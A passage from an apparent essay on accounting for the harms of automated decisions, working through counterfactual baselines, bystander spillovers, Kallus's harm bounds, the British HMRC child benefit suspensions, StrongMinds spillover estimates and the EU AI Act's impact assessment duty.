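In the invented household where a program flags both parents, each parent loses three months and each of the two children loses one. With equal weights, H is 8 months and H_S is 6. *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argued that any evaluation of fairness must consider how people's well-being would differ under other designs. The formula makes this comparison, but its result depends on several choices that evaluators should state.

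### The choices behind a total

The amount of harm depends first on the alternative the system is compared with. Suppose a system wrongly stops payments to 100 families a year, and caseworkers checking files by hand would wrongly stop 60. The system harms 100 more families than having no checks would, but only 40 more than the caseworkers would. An agency deciding whether to replace its caseworkers needs the figure of 40, while one deciding whether to check claims at all needs the figure of 100.

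The next step is to list the people affected. A reasonable order is to start with everyone at the address, then add relatives who give or receive support, people waiting for the same officials, and people who might stop claiming out of fear. The total is calculated by person instead of by decision, so a grandmother with two flagged daughters is counted once, with the combined effect of both flags. The household is not always the right place to end the list, as the example of the coworkers in Uruguay showed.

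Each entry also needs a note on its evidence, such as "measured in this trial", "borrowed from another program" or "unknown". Leaving an unknown effect out of the sum treats it as zero. Evaluators also can't call the remaining total a minimum, because the missing effect could be a benefit, as when jailing a parent appeared to help children in Ohio.

Money is the easiest thing to count twice. In the opening example, a false match cost a mother $600, and the grandmother lent her $200. The table also includes invented figures for distress.

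| | Money lost that month | Weeks of distress |
|---|---|---|
| Household budget | $400 | |
| Mother | | 4 |
| Partner | | 3 |
| Two children | | 2 each |
| Grandmother | $200 | 1 |
| Total | $600 | 12 |

If researchers asked each of the four people in the household how much the household had lost, the answers would add up to $1,600. Adding the grandmother's $200 would bring the total to $1,800, three times the real loss of $600. Weeks of distress, unlike a shared financial loss, can be added across people because each person's distress is separate. The total is 12 weeks, and an evaluation of the mother alone would find only 4 of them.

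The two columns can still overlap. Losing $600 is harmful largely because of its effects on people, so converting it into weeks of distress and adding those to the second column would count some of the harm twice. It is safer to report two totals. Repayment also affects them differently. If the agency repays the $600 and the mother repays her loan, the money column returns to zero unless someone paid a late fee, but the 12 weeks of distress remain.

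Weights depend on values more than on evidence. Giving children double weight raises the 12 weeks to 16. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people picked by chance, and the other harms only members of one poor minority. Most of us would object more to the second. The paper suggests adding up the harm, then adding a penalty, α, if the average harm in some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount, β. Evaluators have to name the groups in advance, which prevents them from looking for a convenient group afterward. But they still have to choose α and β, and a large enough α will outweigh everything else in the account.

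Finally, evaluators must decide whether benefits to some people cancel harm to others. If a system causes one family three months of hardship and spares three other families one month each, H is zero. That trade may be acceptable, but a reader who sees only the zero cannot tell that there was one. Reporting the harm and the benefit alongside the difference makes the trade visible and adds only two lines.

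### The British child benefit checks

Published figures can help fill in an account of harm, as the British travel-record checks show. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that about 6.9 million families receive child benefit for 11.7 million children, an average of 1.7 per family. HMRC later accepted 14,156 (59 percent) of the 23,794 claims it had suspended. At 1.7 children per family, that comes to about 24,000 children whose families temporarily lost a valid payment.

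These children were exposed to a possible harm, which is different from measured harm. The suspensions varied in length. HMRC opened most of its enquiries after mid-September 2025 and had settled 76 percent of the valid claims by mid-November. It could not tell the auditors how long families waited on average.

The count of children is approximate. Families who travel may have more or fewer children than average, and the total would be about 21,000 at 1.5 children per family or 28,000 at 2. Some of the accepted claims may also have been invalid, because HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

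How much of this exposure to count depends on what HMRC would otherwise have done. If it had not used travel records, none of the 14,156 families would have been exposed. HMRC could also have used the records but kept the employment check that it dropped after its pilot. When it brought back a simpler version, the check cleared 5,327 families, with perhaps 9,000 children. Dropping the check therefore exposed a little over a third of the families, or somewhat fewer if the original check was stricter, as HMRC says it was.

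HMRC compared the suspensions with a different alternative, asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time. It judged that a small administrative burden on some eligible families was preferable. If the form took ten minutes, the 6.9 million families would spend 1.15 million hours on it, or 81 hours for every family with a wrongly suspended claim. A simple sum could therefore favor the suspensions, even though ten minutes is trivial and two months without the money may not be.

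Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which enough moderate headaches add up to more harm than one early death. Their penalty for concentrated harm is one way to resist that conclusion. The British case has a simpler solution, because HMRC had options other than forms for everyone and immediate suspensions.

From March 2026, HMRC gave parents at least a month to reply before stopping any payment. It estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first round of checks. If each of the 9,010 families it found ineligible had two children, paying them all for one more month would have cost about £1.7 million, some of which HMRC could have reclaimed. HMRC could therefore have avoided much of the harm for a small fraction of the savings. Subtracting the families' harm from the £60 million would hide this and might make the first round look worthwhile.

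By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, and it cited the low figure as a sign of how claimants had fared. Those 51 people make up 0.4 percent of the families with accepted claims. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be paid, so the figure mostly reflects who complained and could prove such harm.

### What an average can hide

Even a well-run trial shows only the net change in a group. Suppose 10 percent of families fall behind on rent without a system and 12 percent do with it. The system might have harmed 2 percent of families and helped none, or harmed as many as 12 percent and helped 10 percent. The table shows these two extremes for 100 families.

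| | Behind on rent either way | Harmed | Helped | Never behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 10 | 2 | 0 | 88 |
| Most harmed | 0 | 12 | 10 | 78 |

Both rows produce exactly the same trial results, because researchers never see the same family with and without the system. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these limits are the tightest possible. If p₀ is the share with a bad outcome without the system and p₁ the share with it, the share harmed lies between

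max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Here that is between 2 and 12 percent, and a larger trial would not narrow the range.

Dividing families by what researchers knew about them beforehand can narrow the range for the share of families harmed. Suppose half of the families have savings, and their rate of falling behind rises from 0 to 10 percent. The other half have none, and their rate falls from 20 to 14 percent. The overall rate still goes from 10 to 12 percent, but the system must have harmed at least a tenth of the families with savings, or 5 percent of all families. The share of all families harmed is now between 5 and 12 percent.

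Kallus assumes that a decision about one person doesn't affect other people's outcomes. When spillovers stay within households, evaluators can still use Kallus's bounds if they treat each household as one unit and ask whether anyone in it had a bad outcome.

### Defining harm to one person

The gap between net change and harm also matters for the definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare each action with a default action, such as giving no treatment:

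harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

U is the person's well-being. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the action made the person worse off, so gains in other cases cannot cancel the losses. Benefit has the same formula with the two terms swapped, and Richens and colleagues prove that the expected change in well-being equals expected benefit minus expected harm.

One example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The survival rate is 80 percent with either treatment. But Treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients killed by Treatment 2, or 10 percent of all patients, would have lived without it. Decision makers who care about this difference can count each unit of harm as 1 + λ units, where λ is their aversion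 to causing harm.

The result depends heavily on the default. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to do nothing, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The same would be true of a benefit agency that left every new claim unanswered. They use a default level of well-being, d, instead of a default action. If u is how well off the person is and u′ is how well off another decision would have left them, the harm caused by the decision is

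max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Suppose d is a family having the $600 it is entitled to. Leaving its valid claim unpaid then does $600 of harm, even if another decision would have paid $700 by mistake. By the same reasoning, correctly stopping a payment that a family was not entitled to does no harm. That may be right for deciding whom to compensate, but the children in that family also eat less. H would include these children, and an account can list correct stops on a separate line so that readers can decide whether to count them.

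The definition also requires that the decision caused the outcome, which is harder to establish when something else would have caused it anyway. Say one program wrongly stops a mother's payment on Monday. A second program has made the same false match and would have stopped the payment on Tuesday if the first had not. She would still have lost the money if either program alone had been switched off, so two evaluations that each compared the outcome with and without one program would both report no harm.

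Beckers and colleagues avoid this by using Halpern's definition of causation. It lets them hold other actual facts fixed when testing whether the first program caused the loss, including the fact that the second program never stopped the payment. With that fixed, switching off the first program leaves the mother with her money, so the first program harmed her. If both programs had stopped the payment on the same day, only the two together would count as the cause.

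Both ways of reasoning are useful. An agency thinking of closing only the first program should know that the mother would gain nothing, but a court deciding who owes her compensation should not conclude that nobody does. A harm account can cover both cases by comparing her situation under both programs with her situation under neither, and counting the $600 once.

### How one weak estimate can drive a total

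Evaluators with no data on bystanders may be tempted to borrow a multiplier from other research. The Happier Lives Institute's *The wellbeing cost effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024) does something similar for benefits instead of harms. StrongMinds is a charity that offers group therapy for depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, and the institute compares charities by how much they improve people's well-being. It multiplies the effect on the person in therapy by

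1 + r × (n − 1)

where n is the number of people in the household and r is the *spillover ratio*, the average effect on each other member as a share of the effect on the recipient.

The institute's earlier analysis used a ratio r of 53 percent and a household size n of 5.9, which gives a multiplier of 3.6. GiveWell, which also evaluates charities, reviewed this analysis in 2023 and preferred a ratio of 15 percent and a household size of 5.3, which gives a multiplier of 1.6. The table applies both estimates to the same effect on the recipient, 1.7 units, so only the household estimates differ. One unit is a one-standard-deviation improvement in mental health that lasts a year.

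| Estimate | Spillover ratio | Multiplier | Household total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute, original | 53% | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| The same, after fixing an error | 38% | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| GiveWell, 2023 | 15% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Happier Lives Institute, 2024 | 16% | 1.6 | 2.7 |

In the first row, 72 percent of the total benefit went to people who had no therapy. The evidence for this came from three studies, which found an average improvement of 0.66 standard deviations for recipients and 0.35 for the family member measured. The confidence interval for the family members' improvement included zero. One of the three studies had found that parents got slightly worse when their children had therapy, but the institute had recorded the result with the wrong sign.

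GiveWell also objected more generally to applying these results to everyone in the household. Two of the studies treated people caring for children with severe illnesses, partly to improve their relationships with those children, and then measured the same children, who probably benefited more than an average relative would. The calculation still used the children's ratio for the whole household. GiveWell's own figure of 15 percent is also a best guess, with a range from 5 to 25 percent.

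The 2024 analysis has more data, but 83 percent of the observations come from one study. Half of its authors favored a ratio of 12 percent and half favored 21 percent, so they averaged the two. They rated the quality of the evidence "very low". Their provisional range for the ratio is 0 to 50 percent, which gives a multiplier of 1 to about 2.9 for a StrongMinds household. These weaknesses make the agreement between the last two rows less reassuring.

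Setting the ratio to zero would not be cautious either, because with four other people in a household, a ratio of only 25 percent makes their combined harm as large as the decision subject's. An account should show the subject's harm and the bystanders' harm on separate lines, state the ratio and its source, and give the total at both ends of the ratio's plausible range.

A ratio for therapy is also a poor guide to the harm from stopped benefits. The institute found in earlier work that cash has a larger spillover ratio than therapy, so it estimates a separate ratio for each kind of program. Nobody should apply such a multiplier to money. With a ratio of 50 percent and three other people in the home, a stopped payment of $600 would be counted as a loss of $1,500, although the household lost only $600.

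### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some agencies to write down part of such an account. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those that help authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The requirement also covers organizations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

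The assessment must describe how the organization will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must describe the arrangements for human oversight and what the organization will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organization must then report the results to a regulator and update the assessment when its details change. The Act originally set this duty to start on August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves the date to December 2, 2027.

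"Affected" is broad enough to include a claimant's children, partner and relatives. But the Act does not name them or require anyone to estimate their number, measure what happens to them or compare the system with an alternative. An agency could probably satisfy Article 27 with a paragraph about claimants. According to Beckers and colleagues, the Commission recorded stakeholders' requests to define "harm" when it drafted the law, and the draft used "harm" or "harmful" more than 29 times.

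The duty to do an assessment also depends more on the technology than on the damage it can do. Software that only compares two databases using rules people wrote probably does not count as AI under the Act, so a program like the British one would not need an assessment even in an EU country. The Dutch risk model probably would, because it learned from past claims. The "all-or-nothing" repayment rule would not need a separate assessment, although it may have done more of the harm than the model did.

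### Entries a model evaluation could report now

Developers of general AI models could start a harm account with information they already have or could collect without contacting anyone's family.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Alternative | The previous model, tested on the same scenarios |
| People at risk in each test | Harmful replies that mainly endanger the user, separately from those that mainly endanger someone else |
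| Advice about conflicts | Share of replies that consider the absent person's interests |
| Exposure | Estimated number of users who ask about a conflict with someone they know |
| Incidents in real use | Outsiders affected, whether the developer told them, and whether it put the harm right |
| Outcomes for bystanders | "Not measured", until a trial measures them |

The exposure entry should count users, not conversations. If a woman discusses her husband with a chatbot ten times, counting conversations would count him ten times. If he uses the chatbot too, each of them is both a user and a bystander. An account that covered both groups would list each person once and combine the effects of both roles.

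Suppose a model has 10 million users and 3 percent of them ask about a quarrel in a given month. If each of them has one quarrel with one person, and few of those people are quarreling with more than one user, about 300,000 absent people are involved. If the new model's advice leaves out the absent person's side for 40 percent of these users, up from 30 percent with the previous model, the update exposes about 30,000 more people a month to one-sided advice. As with the British children, this figure would count people exposed to possible harm. A developer could use it to decide whether the problem is big enough to justify a trial with couples, and to estimate how many people a fix would reach.
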